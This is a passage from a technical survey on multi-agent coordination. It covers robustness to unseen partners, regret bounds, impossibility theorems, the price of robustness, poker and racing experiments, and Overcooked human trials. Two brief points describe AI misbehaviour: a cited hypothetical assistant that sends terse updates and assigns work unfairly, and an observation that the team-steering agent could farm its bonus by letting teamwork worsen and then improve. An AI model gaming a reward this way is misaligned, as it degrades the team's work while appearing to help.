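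In Villin and colleagues' three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the test partners were within a distance of 0.5 of the training partners. With T = 3 and q = 5, the lemma allows a loss of 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points. The maximin agent was guaranteed 3 points with the training partners, so the lemma guarantees it only −8.25 with the test partners. This bound is too loose to be informative, because scores in this game cannot be negative. The agent's lowest score with the test partners was still 3.

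Closeness to a training partner also doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its average score. The people who use the agent might all resemble its worst training partner, in which case its average score with them could be as low as its worst-case score.

### Partners who never forgive a mistake

Real partners also react to the agent. Treating a long relationship as one long game allows for this, but it makes T much larger. Over 100 games of 400 steps, the limit of 2/T falls to 0.00005, so it is no longer practical to assume that a new partner is close enough to a training partner. The ego agent might instead learn about its partner as they work together.

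*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that no learning method can succeed with every adaptive partner. In its first example, the same two players repeat a game indefinitely, and both receive the score shown.

| Ego agent's action | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
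| RIGHT | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner goes left as long as the ego agent has always played LEFT, but plays safe forever after a single RIGHT. Another does the same with left and right swapped. An agent that knew which partner it had would score 2 in every round. The ego agent has to make its first move without knowing this, and that move is a permanent mistake with one of the two partners. The best it can do is toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. It then averages 1.5 per round with either partner, and its regret of 0.5 per round doesn't shrink however long the game lasts.

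External regret, a common measure of learning, does not capture this loss. It compares the agent's score with what a single repeated action would have earned against the partner's actual moves. Once the partner plays safe in every round, LEFT and RIGHT both earn 1, so these rounds add no external regret. The regret R(π,σ) includes the loss because it compares the agent with the best response, which would have kept the partner cooperating. In repeated games, researchers call this kind of comparison policy regret.

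People do give up on machines, even if they don't hold grudges mechanically. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a team lead spends weeks teaching an AI assistant to be considerate, but it keeps sending terse updates and assigning work unfairly. The team stops telling it about personal constraints, and the team lead eventually abandons it.

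### Partners who do forgive

An agent can fail to learn to cooperate even with a forgiving partner. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner open-ended if the ego agent can always recover, meaning that whatever has happened so far, committing to one action permanently earns the same long-run average score as committing to it from the start would have. For any learning method, they construct an open-ended partner with whom it fails in a game with N actions, where the team scores 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise.

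If the method always eventually settles on one action, the partner moves at random until the ego agent has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner matches only the action that the ego agent was least likely to settle on. The ego agent has probably settled on a different action, which matches the partner's random moves one time in N, and it has stopped looking for a better one.

If the method never stops trying new actions, the partner predicts how long the ego agent will stay with its current action. The partner then moves at random for at least that long and cooperates only afterward. Any action would have scored 1 per round if the ego agent had kept playing it, but the ego agent nearly always switches too soon.

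A method can also leave it to chance whether it ever settles. The partner then uses whichever of the two strategies does more damage, and the regret per round is at least about

½ · ((N − 2)/N)².

This is 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

These partners need to know exactly how the ego agent learns, and no human partner knows that. For learning methods that aren't guaranteed to settle, the partner's strategy might not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable method could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for every partner, but it doesn't show that people are likely to defeat a learning agent.

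The positive results hold only for partners with limited patience, meaning that after a fixed number of rounds, the score from an action must be a good guide to its long-run value, whatever happened earlier. Some ordinary ways of learning break this condition. Suppose a partner counts all the ego agent's past moves and responds to the most common one. After 1,000 rounds of LEFT, the ego agent has to play RIGHT for more than 1,000 rounds before the partner follows. If it tries RIGHT for only 500 rounds, it scores 0 throughout and may wrongly conclude that RIGHT doesn't work.

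A partner with a short memory is easier to learn about. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines such a partner as one whose policy is a fixed function of the ego agent's last m policies. Once the ego agent has kept the same policy for m games in a row, it sees the partner's settled response to that policy.

Limited memory is still not enough when each round is itself a game with many steps. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies this case for opponents who may have aims of their own, including partners who share the ego agent's goal. If the opponent's memory is unlimited, total regret can grow in proportion to the number of games, so average regret per game may never shrink. Even if the opponent's memory is limited and its response rule is fixed, the learner may have to try a large share of all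 its policies. Two actions, ten states and three steps per game already give 2³⁰ deterministic policies, or about a billion.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's learning methods work if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies. Total regret then grows with the square root of the number of games, so halving the average regret takes about four times as many games. The assumption of similar responses seems reasonable for many human partners, who are unlikely to change their whole approach because the agent takes a slightly different route. But it can fail when a small difference has a special meaning to the partner, as a signal does.

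### Rational partners

Another way to exclude the most difficult partners is to assume that they look after their own interests. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) requires each partner to have low external regret, whoever it plays with. The grudge-holding partner fails this test if the ego agent returns to LEFT after its mistake. The partner could then earn 2 by going left but earns only 1 by playing safe, so its regret grows by 1 every round. The partners in the impossibility theorem also fail, because they keep moving at random while the ego agent repeats an action they could match.

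When all agents share the same reward, the ego agent can guarantee the team a nearly optimal average reward if the partner has low regret. For example, the ego agent can play LEFT in every round. The partner could then earn 2 per round by always going left too, so if its external regret is at most 0.1 per round over 100 rounds, the team must average at least 1.9 out of 2. The ego agent needs no training partners or recordings for this, only knowledge of the rewards and enough rounds for the partner to adjust.

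The right-types in the small game are not rational in this sense, since they go right even with an agent that always plays LEFT. A designer who relies on partners to adjust therefore gives up protection against those who can't or won't. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek doubt that most people follow a learning rule with low external regret. They also propose a weaker standard, which requires a partner only to do about as well as someone who responds to the other player's most common past behavior. An agent that always plays LEFT is easy to learn about under either standard. Carroll and colleagues' impression that people adjusted to their agents' habits is consistent with partners learning in this way, but it isn't a measurement of regret.

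Private preferences make cooperation harder, because the ego agent may not know which solution suits its partner. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) gives the example of two surgeons who operate together repeatedly. Their payoffs depend on the pace each one chooses, but when the paces differ, it doesn't matter which surgeon chooses which.

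| Pace of the two surgeons | Experienced surgeon's payoff | Inexperienced surgeon's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 7 | 7 |
| Both balanced | 6 | 6 |
| Both fast | 4 | 2 |
| One fast, one balanced | 5 | 4 |
| One balanced, one cautious | 4 | 5 |
| One fast, one cautious | 3 | 3 |

Both surgeons do best if both are cautious. But if both are balanced, neither gains by changing alone, so two rational surgeons can get stuck there. An experienced surgeon may also start too fast if they assume a new colleague is experienced.

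Surgeons can reveal how experienced they are by the way they begin. An experienced surgeon and an inexperienced one might both be cautious in the first few operations, after which the experienced one gradually speeds up while the other stays cautious. Other ways of beginning could reveal the same information, and the staff of a hospital may have settled on any of them.

This is the problem behind the coded openings that Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) describe. The 2023 paper points out that any sequence of moves could serve as the code, because adding a code to a group of rational agents who cooperate well produces another such group. A designer who knows only that the members are rational and cooperate well therefore cannot tell which code to use.

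An agent that fails the code can do badly even though its partner remains rational. Suppose the partner's reward depends only on what the ego agent does. One kind of partner earns 4 if the agent takes action A and 2 if it takes action B, and the other kind earns the reverse. Since the partner's own moves don't affect its reward, it can play in any way without regret, including one that reveals nothing about its preference. An agent that has failed the opening can then only guess which kind of partner it has, and is wrong half the time.

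### How much data a code requires

We can calculate how many recordings a newcomer needs to learn the code. Suppose each player has N actions and the opening lasts k rounds, so two players can produce N^(2k) different openings. Assume that all are equally likely and that one opening is no guide to another. Let M be the number of different openings in the recordings.

1. A new partner calls for an opening that isn't in the recordings with probability 1 − M/N^(2k).
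2. The newcomer then has to guess its own k moves. It gets them all right with probability N^(−k) and fails with probability 1 − N^(−k).
3. The overall probability of failure is therefore (1 − M/N^(2k)) · (1 − N^(−k)).

To keep this at or below δ, the newcomer needs

M ≥ N^(2k) · (1 − δ/(1 − N^(−k))).

With two actions, five signaling rounds and an acceptable failure rate of 10%, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible openings, and the newcomer must have seen at least 919 of them. Because some recordings contain the same opening, collecting 919 different ones would take about 2,300 recordings on average. With ten signaling rounds, the minimum rises to about 944,000 openings.

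The 2024 preprint gives this growth rate as N^(2k) in the theorem statement and N^(3k) in the proof. The rate in the proof can't be right, because there are only N^(2k) possible openings. In the published version, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues replaced the result with a different construction, in which each player issues a challenge and the other must give the right reply. The number of recordings needed to avoid large losses still grows exponentially with the length of the opening.

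They also show that the code's length is limited by how much regret rational partners will tolerate, because signaling can reduce a player's reward. If partners tolerate an average regret of 5% of the maximum payoff over 100 rounds, they can use about five rounds for a code that earns them nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, the same tolerance allows a code of about 50 rounds.

The calculation gives a worst case because it treats openings as unrelated to one another. Human signals usually have some structure, so an agent that has seen several surgeons speed up gradually can probably recognize another who speeds up at a slightly different rate.

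### Imitate, then commit

Imitating a member for the whole game takes far more recordings than learning the code, and small errors can lead to situations that never occur in the recordings. In Çelikok and colleagues' example, the team was silent in reaction to the assistant, so conversations between people would contain few examples of how to respond to that silence.

Loftin and colleagues' alternative, which limits imitation to the opening phase, works as follows:

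1. In each opening round, the ego agent looks up what members did after the same history in the recordings, and chooses among those moves with the same frequencies. If the history isn't there, it moves at random.
2. At the end of the opening phase, it counts how often each pair of moves occurred.
3. It draws one of the partner's moves at random, in proportion to how often the partner made it.
4. For the rest of the game, it plays its own moves in the proportions in which it played them alongside that move.

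Suppose both players went left in six of ten opening rounds and right in the other four. The ego agent then commits to LEFT with probability 0.6 and to RIGHT with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the partner privately earns 3 when both go left, 1 when both go right and nothing otherwise. It averaged 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 per round in the opening phase, and it can expect the same average afterward by matching the ego agent's choice.

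A partner can always do at least as well after the commitment as it did on average in the opening phase, and a rational partner will come close to doing so. The opening phase goes well because the ego agent passes for a member, and members cooperate well with each other. The agent needs the recordings only to pass for a member during this phase. Loftin and colleagues measure success by the partner's payoff, since the agent is there to help. They compare it with the lowest payoff the partner would get in any good equilibrium.

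The shortfall has one part that depends on the data. For an opening phase of t rounds and K recordings, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues limit this part to

N^(2(t+1)) · t · ln K / K,

with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. The length of the whole game doesn't appear in it. With two actions and an opening phase of five rounds, about 3 million recordings are enough to bring it down to 0.1. For an agent that imitates a member through all 100 rounds of a game, the same formula gives about 10⁶⁶.

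However, the opening phase has to be longer than the code, because the method assumes that members already do well on average by the end of that phase, and the average includes the signaling rounds. If five signaling rounds earn nothing and the average may fall only 10% short of a good solution, the opening phase must last 50 rounds. The formula then requires about 10³⁵ recordings.

This figure is probably far too high for most real groups, because the formula counts every possible history separately. If members repeat one agreed pair of moves after exchanging signals, the rest of the opening phase adds hardly anything to learn, and the amount of data needed would depend mainly on the length of the code. But the theorem doesn't assume that groups behave this way.

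### What "robust to unseen humans" can mean

If people behave like the training partners but in different proportions, an agent is robust when its average regret stays below κ·r, or below its largest training regret. A designer can partly check this assumption after release by matching the person in each recorded game to the most similar training partner. A growing share of games that fit no training partner would be a warning that the limits no longer apply.

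Robustness to people who closely resemble a training partner is much harder to check. In a 400-step game, when choosing between two actions, a person's probability of picking either one must be within a quarter of a percentage point of the training partner's. Estimating one person's probability with a standard error that small takes up to 40,000 observations of the same choice. Tests with new people can show how well the agent does on average, within the limits of a small panel, but they can't establish that everyone else is this close to a training partner.

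For people who adapt, the guarantee covers average performance over repeated rounds, not performance in the first few. A rational partner with an average regret of 0.1 over 100 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, may still have the maximum regret of 1 in ten of them. Those ten can all come at the beginning, while the two are getting used to each other. Such early losses may be acceptable in a kitchen, but they are more serious in Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' hospital example, where each round is an operation.

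## What robustness costs typical partners, and how adaptation lowers the cost

An agent that prepares for difficult partners usually gives up some of its score with ordinary ones. The price of robustness is the average score under the nominal mix that a designer sacrifices for worst-case protection. The term comes from a 2004 article by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim on optimization with uncertain data. Let π₀ be the best policy for the nominal mix β₀, and let π_B be the policy with the highest worst-case score over an uncertainty set B. The price is then

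U(π₀,β₀) − U(π_B,β₀).

In the small game with 90% left-types, LEFT averages 9 points and ALONE averages 6, so the protection ALONE gives lowers the average by 3 points. The loss falls entirely on left-types, who each lose 4 points, while each right-type gains 6 (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3).

A robust policy can't score higher on average than π₀ with the nominal mix if π₀ is the best policy for that mix, but training doesn't always find the best policy. That is why Villin and colleagues' maximin agent could average more than the equal-weight agent in Collaborative Cooking, although it averaged less with its training partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

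### How the price changes with the uncertainty set

Enlarging the uncertainty set adds mixes without removing any, so it can't raise any policy's worst-case score or the best guarantee. Under contamination, LEFT's worst case in the small game is 9 × (1 − ρ). The best guarantee falls from 9 at ρ = 0 to 6 at ρ = 1/3 and then stays there, because ALONE scores 6 with every partner.

The loss in performance with typical partners doesn't have to rise as steadily as the guaranteed performance falls. Suppose three types of partner are equally common, and the designer has two plans.

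| Plan | Scores with the three types | Average | Average with the worst two | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 8, 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Y | 4, 5, 12 | 7 | 4.5 | 4 |

A designer who wants no protection chooses Y. One who uses conditional value at risk to guard against the worst two thirds of partners chooses X and loses 1 point on average. If the designer guards against the worst third instead, Y is again the better plan and there is no average loss.

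Contamination rules out such reversals because its worst case is a weighted average of the nominal average and the lowest score. A larger ρ puts more weight on the lowest score, so the chosen policy's lowest score never falls and its nominal average never rises. A designer can trace a curve of the available compromises by trying values of ρ between 0 and 1. In the small game this curve is a straight line. An agent that plays ALONE in a share a of its games averages 9 − 3a overall and 6a with right-types, so giving up one point of the overall average always adds two points with right-types.

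### A measured curve from poker

In other games, an agent can get most of the protection while giving up little performance. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this tradeoff in two-player Texas hold'em. Poker is competitive, so the safest choice is an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. However, that strategy wins little from opponents with obvious weaknesses.

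The method starts from a model of the opponent and modifies the game so that, in each hand, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play any strategy. This corresponds to the contamination uncertainty set with ρ = 1 − p. The player's equilibrium strategy in the modified game is called a restricted Nash response. Setting p to 1 gives a best response to the model, and setting it to 0 gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same limit on its worst-case losses wins more against the model.

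When they varied p, the curves bent sharply, so a player could remove most of its possible losses to a worst-case opponent by giving up a small part of its winnings against the model. They then ran a tournament in the full game, choosing p so that the worst-case loss in the simplified game used for the calculations was about 100 units per hand. A unit is a thousandth of the smaller bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 units per hand. The averages below cover eight opponents, including the one each response was built to beat.

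| Modeled opponent | Best response: against this opponent | Best response: average | Restricted response: against this opponent | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

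Protection barely reduced winnings against the three S programs, which already play close to equilibrium and have few weaknesses to exploit. It reduced them much more against A60, a failed experimental program that loses heavily to anyone who knows how it plays. A near-equilibrium player with no opponent model averaged 56, about the same as the restricted responses, but won less than they did against every modeled opponent.

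Johanson and colleagues also built a player that chose among four of these responses during matches of 1,000 hands, favoring those that had done well so far. With restricted responses, it scored higher on average than the near-equilibrium player, both against the modeled opponents and against two unrelated programs. With unprotected best responses, all of its success came from exploiting A80, and it did badly against the unrelated programs. An adaptive player therefore still benefits from robust strategies, because it makes some of its choices before it knows its opponent.

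### What repeated play changes

Suppose the ego agent plays the small game for 100 rounds with the same partner, whose type never changes. After the first round, the agent can see which way the partner went.

| Policy | Average total under the nominal mix | Total with a right-type |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT every round | 900 | 0 |
| ALONE every round | 600 | 600 |
| LEFT once, then match the partner | 999 | 990 |
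| ALONE once, then match the partner | 996 | 996 |

Without adaptation, robustness lowers the score by 3 points per round, or 3T over T rounds. With adaptation, it lowers the total by 3 points, because both adaptive policies score 10 in every round after the first. The robust adaptive policy averages 10T − 4 in total, which is more than LEFT's 9T when T > 4.

This result holds only if the agent can tell the types apart. If working alone keeps it from seeing which way the partner goes, it learns nothing by opening with ALONE. Over two or more rounds, it then gets the best guarantee by tossing a coin between LEFT and RIGHT in the first round, which averages 5 points and reveals the partner's type. The loss rises from 3 to 4 points but still doesn't grow with T. A permanent misjudgment is worse because the losses accumulate. If the first round misleads the agent about 5% of partners and it never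 changes its mind, it loses an average of half a point in every later round.

The partner also has to forgive early mistakes. With a partner like Loftin and Oliehoek's, who plays safe forever after one wrong move, an early mistake lowers the agent's score for the rest of the game. In surgery, some early errors can't be undone, even with a patient colleague.

### Racing against unknown drivers

The clearest joint test of robustness and adaptation comes from car racing, which is competitive rather than cooperative. *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) presents a driver for one-tenth-scale cars. The driver wins a two-lap race by finishing before its opponent, and a crash counts as a loss.

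Before a race, their program uses self-play to generate a population of fast drivers. The drivers differ in how much weight they give to features of a path, such as its sharpest curve. The program then picks ten that are fast and unlike one another.

During a race, the car keeps a running belief about which of the ten its opponent resembles:

1. It compares the opponent's recent moves with what the different drivers would have done, and shifts its belief toward those that fit.
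2. It draws eight drivers at random according to this belief, with repeats allowed.
3. It calculates the expected cost of each path it could take under the worst mix in a chi-squared set around those eight draws.
4. It follows the path with the lowest worst-case cost.

At the largest radius tested, the set contains every mix of the eight draws, so the car plans for the worst driver among them. The radius stays the same throughout the race, but the protection weakens as the car's estimate of its opponent narrows. If all eight draws are the same driver, the worst case equals the average.

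Sinha and colleagues simulated 40 races against each of the ten drivers at every setting. The cars were physically identical, so a driver no better than its opponents would win about half its races. The last column gives the share of moments in which the cars were less than half a second from a collision.

| Radius divided by 8 | Win rate without adaptation | Win rate with adaptation | Near-collisions without adaptation |
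|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 7.9% |
| 0.025 | 0.593 | 0.600 | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.538 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.573 | 5.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.593 | 5.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.590 | 5.8% |

The most robust car won only half its races without adaptation, but with adaptation it did as well as a car with almost no protection. The benefit was statistically significant at every robustness setting from 0.2 upward. The car usually identified its opponent within about 15 seconds.

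Near-collisions fell by about 40% as the setting rose to 0.2, but larger sets did not reduce them further. Without adaptation, the largest set would have led to more lost races than 0.2, with no measurable gain in safety.

The near-collision figures come only from races without adaptation. An adaptive car drives more aggressively as it identifies its opponent, so it may lose some safety as it regains performance. Frequent crashes would have lowered its win rate, but near-collisions would not. The experiments therefore only partly test Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that adaptation restores performance without sacrificing safety.

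They also raced the car against two hand-programmed drivers that were not in the generated population. Each win rate below comes from 180 simulated races.

| Opponent | Almost no robustness, no adaptation | Almost no robustness, adaptation | High robustness, no adaptation | High robustness, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hand-written driver | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.483 | 0.717 |
| Second hand-written driver | 0.494 | 0.589 | 0.572 | 0.739 |

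The car with both robustness and adaptation did best against each of the two unfamiliar drivers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar driver matches none of the ten, so the car stays uncertain and keeps its protection against surprising moves. Among the adaptive cars, however, high robustness made a clear difference only against the second driver. The gap of 0.034 against the first is within the margin of error, and two drivers are too few to establish a pattern.

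In races between two physical cars, identifying the opponent took about four times as many observations as in simulation, partly because the cars had to estimate their positions from noisy sensors. Slower identification prolongs the cautious early part of an encounter, which further reduces performance with typical partners. Teammates may be easier to identify than racing opponents because they have a reason to make their intentions clear.

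### Inferring the partner in cooperative games

Two recent methods for Overcooked also infer the partner's type during play, but neither places an uncertainty set around the inferred belief. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents one of them, TALENTS, which trains a generative model on games between simulated partners and sorts its latent codes into types. The ego agent then trains with partners of each type and is told which type its partner is.

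With a new partner, TALENTS has to estimate the type. At each step, it compares the partner's move with the predictions for all the types and raises the weight of those that predicted it well. It then adjusts every weight w by a rule called fixed share:

w ← (1 − α) · w + α/K,

where K is the number of types and α is a small constant. With five types and α = 0.05, no weight can fall below 1%. This minimum matters when a partner changes strategy. In a test where a different partner took over halfway through the game, a version without the rule couldn't revise its belief and scored less in the second half.

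The paper argues that fixed share also limits the damage from a new partner, since the agent will do no worse than if it played a best response to the most similar known type. But the mathematical guarantee covers only how well the agent predicts the partner's moves. Good predictions don't ensure a good team score, because partners who act almost identically can still need different responses.

The table gives average scores with 12 held-out partners in a version of Overcooked that has two recipes and timed orders. All three agents trained with partners that had private preferences. GAMMA's agent learns from generated partners too, but receives no estimate of their type.

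| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In the Ring layout, the single best response scored only 289 when it trained with a Fictitious Co-Play population, against 596 for TALENTS. It almost matched TALENTS when it trained with a population that had better coverage, so coverage largely made up for the lack of explicit inference there.

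Practicing more with difficult partners can make an agent less skilled at the task itself, as happened to TALENTS in Forced Coordination. Neither cook can work alone there, so games with unskilled training partners give the agent almost no reward to learn from. TALENTS practices more often with partners it does badly with, so it played even more of these unproductive games.

In an online study with 119 people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives, and participants trusted it more than the single best response. TALENTS was also trained differently from the alternatives, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of inferring the partner's type.

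An agent with a memory could in principle learn to recognize its partner without this machinery, but Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) show in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that ordinary training often fails to teach it to. In their example, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Each Alice has her own private code for turning numbers into letters. Bob can guess the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or decline and score 0. Both see the answer after each of the 16 rounds.

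A careful Bob can decline the first time he sees a letter and guess correctly whenever it comes back. If numbers and letters match one to one, he can also work out the fourth letter once he knows three, and he averages about 13 of the 16 possible points without risking a wrong guess. A blind guess averages −0.5 points. But as the number of training partners grew, a single agent trained with all of them settled on a fixed compromise instead of learning to decode each partner.

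Ni and colleagues therefore sort training partners into groups that score well with one another and train a specialist for each group. Neural networks predict the partner's next intention, such as picking up an onion, and the agent uses these predictions to choose which specialist should play. The researchers call this theory of mind, the psychological term for reasoning about what others intend. The method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven layouts when both cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. Its lead in Counter Circuit grew as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75. All the test partners were simulated and came from the same kind of training as the population.

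Neither method starts cautiously. Ni and colleagues' agent starts with a randomly chosen specialist, while TALENTS always acts on the type with the highest weight, however small its lead. In the small game, this is like starting with LEFT or RIGHT when ALONE guarantees more. Both papers report average scores rather than the lowest score with any partner, so their results show that adaptation helps typical partners but not how much protection against the worst partner it preserves.

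### Steering the partner

Influence-based team steering trains an agent to change its partner's behavior as well as respond to it. *Beyond Partner Diversity* trains a varied pool of teams and gives an agent a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to take a consequential next step. For instance, placing an onion within the other cook's reach may lead that cook to fill the pot.

A second program learns to recognize which of these teams a game in progress resembles. Each team m has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, and the program assigns it a probability p(m). The estimated quality of the current teamwork is

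Q = Σ p(m) · S(m), summed over all teams m.

The ego agent receives an additional bonus when Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose the game looks 70% like a team with quality 0.4 and 30% like one with quality 0.9, which gives Q = 0.55. If the percentages swap, Q rises to 0.75 and the bonus is 0.2. There is no penalty when Q falls, so the agent could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by letting the teamwork get worse and then improve.

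Steering helped most in Pipeline, a kitchen where the cooks have to complete several steps before an onion reaches a pot. With simulated partners, it scored 232 points there, compared with 199 for maximum-entropy training. In Asymmetric Advantages, where rewards come easily, ordinary self-play did slightly better than steering, with 801 points to 776. Steering averaged 187 points with partners controlled by a language model and assigned different personalities, compared with 159 for GAMMA and 134 for maximum-entropy training.

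Thirty people then played in teams of one or two humans with one agent. Steering scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and maximum entropy in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In Pipeline with one human, it scored 251 points, compared with 174 for GAMMA and 217 for maximum entropy. In Forced Coordination with two humans, it scored 479, compared with 423 and 435. People trusted their human teammates more than any of the agents.

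Steering makes the person do some of the adapting that the agent would otherwise do. Someone with a workable routine may have to abandon it because the agent learned that another one scores higher. The paper also acknowledges that the pool may lack the kinds of teamwork people prefer. In the small game, steering would achieve nothing because left-types and right-types never change.

### When worst-case training is worth the price

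The case for worst-case training is strongest when success with one partner can't make up for failure with another. If a surgical robot works well with nine surgeons but fails with the tenth, its good average doesn't help the tenth surgeon's patients. Adaptation offers less protection in surgery than in a kitchen, because the harm may occur before the robot identifies its partner.

A designer who relies on averages can also overlook a minority. If right-types stop using an agent that always plays LEFT, only left-types remain in the usage records, so the agent's average rises from 9 to 10 and the failure no longer appears in the data. A designer who updates the nominal mix from those records will become more confident in LEFT.

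The same protection can be hard to justify for everyday help. ALONE gives nine people in ten a worse result every time. A designer who adds up the benefits would prefer it only if a point for a right-type counted at least six times as much as a point for a left-type. People who find an agent too cautious may also switch to one with no protection at all. Some caution is also wasteful. In Wang, Liu and Blanchet's language-model experiments, guarding against the worst-case score gave poor results. They explain that this objective may not depend on which answers the learned estimate ranks highest, whereas guarding against regret uses the ranking.

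Much of the disagreement goes away when partners work together for long enough and mistakes can be undone. The designer can then use a worst-case policy for the opening and for irreversible actions, and rely on what the agent learns about its partner for the rest. In the 100-round game, a cautious opening loses 3 points out of 999. A single encounter has no later rounds in which to make up the lost points, so the designer has to decide whose score matters more.

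Developers who train language models on people's preferences between answers face a similar choice between groups of users. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of such training, describes a method that gives more weight to the demographic groups the model serves worst. On one benchmark, the method narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by 34% without lowering the average win rate. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) studies a related problem, choosing a mixture of existing models. There, a larger radius raised the win rate in the worst-served group but slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. The groups' preferences differed considerably, mainly between English and other languages. Non-English groups favored Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than the overall ranking suggested, though Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No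 Preference Left Behind*, propose something closer to adaptation. Their method estimates how common different beliefs are within a group and trains the model on the preferences that go with each belief, so that minority views aren't lost in a single compromise answer.

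## What tests with people and held-out partners show

An agent can do well with every simulated partner and still work poorly with people, so researchers also test agents with human participants. Most of these trials use Overcooked and compare average scores, which give some evidence of how an agent performs with typical partners but very little of how it performs with the people it plays worst with.

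### Trials in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues compared agents in a study with 60 people, and later studies followed a similar design. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues tested agents with 114 people in the five standard kitchens. Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data, scored higher than both self-play and an agent trained with a program that imitated recorded people, and participants preferred it. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, volunteers rated the agent trained with hidden-utility partners most helpful.

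*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) then tested GAMMA with 80 people. The table compares this trial with five later ones. The table includes E3T, which trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions.

| New method | People | Kitchens | Agents | Scores | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
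| GAMMA (2024) | 80 | 2 | 9 | GAMMA highest in both kitchens | Mostly favored GAMMA |
| Cross-environment training (2025) | 80 | 2 | 7 | E3T highest | Favored cross-environment training |
| GOAT (2025) | 40 | 2 | 6 | GOAT highest in one kitchen, level with two rivals in the other | Similar to rivals on frustration |
| Team steering (2026) | 30 | 3 | 3 | Steering significantly ahead in 2 of 6 settings | People trusted human teammates more than any agent |
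| State blocking (2026) | 40 | 5 | 7 | State blocking highest in all five | Favored state blocking |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play (2026) | 73 | 2 | 6 | Co-Play highest in both kitchens | Favored Co-Play |

In each of these trials, researchers tested their own new method, and they usually trained the rival agents too. Only Jha et al. report a rival that scored higher than their own agent overall. Liang et al. and Kang et al. let people play for 60 seconds at a time, but in *Beyond Partner Diversity* the game waited at every step until each player had acted. This removes time pressure, so it may hide failures that occur when an agent moves too fast for its partner.

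The main results of all six trials are averages over participants. An average of 90 could mean that everyone scored 90 with an agent, or that 36 of 40 people scored 100 and the other four scored 0. A designer who trains for the worst case needs to know which of these happened.

The researchers could report approximate regret without running new trials, because each participant played with several agents. If somebody scored 100 with one agent and 60 with another, the second agent fell at least 40 points short of what was possible with that person. Scores from single short games are noisy, and picking the best of several exaggerates the gap, so averaging over games would help. Kang and colleagues' participants each played 35 games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens.

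### Whether recordings of people help

Carroll and colleagues trained an agent alongside a model that imitated recorded human play, and it beat agents trained without human data. Strouse and colleagues found the opposite with a larger and more varied simulated population. Liang and colleagues got both results in one trial. Their trial used Counter Circuit and a new version of it, Multi-Strategy Counter, in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives the average scores with people.

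| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-Strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi, with GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Maximum entropy, with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitation of recorded people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Recorded people, with GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
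| Maximum entropy and recorded people, with GAMMA | 91.1 | 93.1 |

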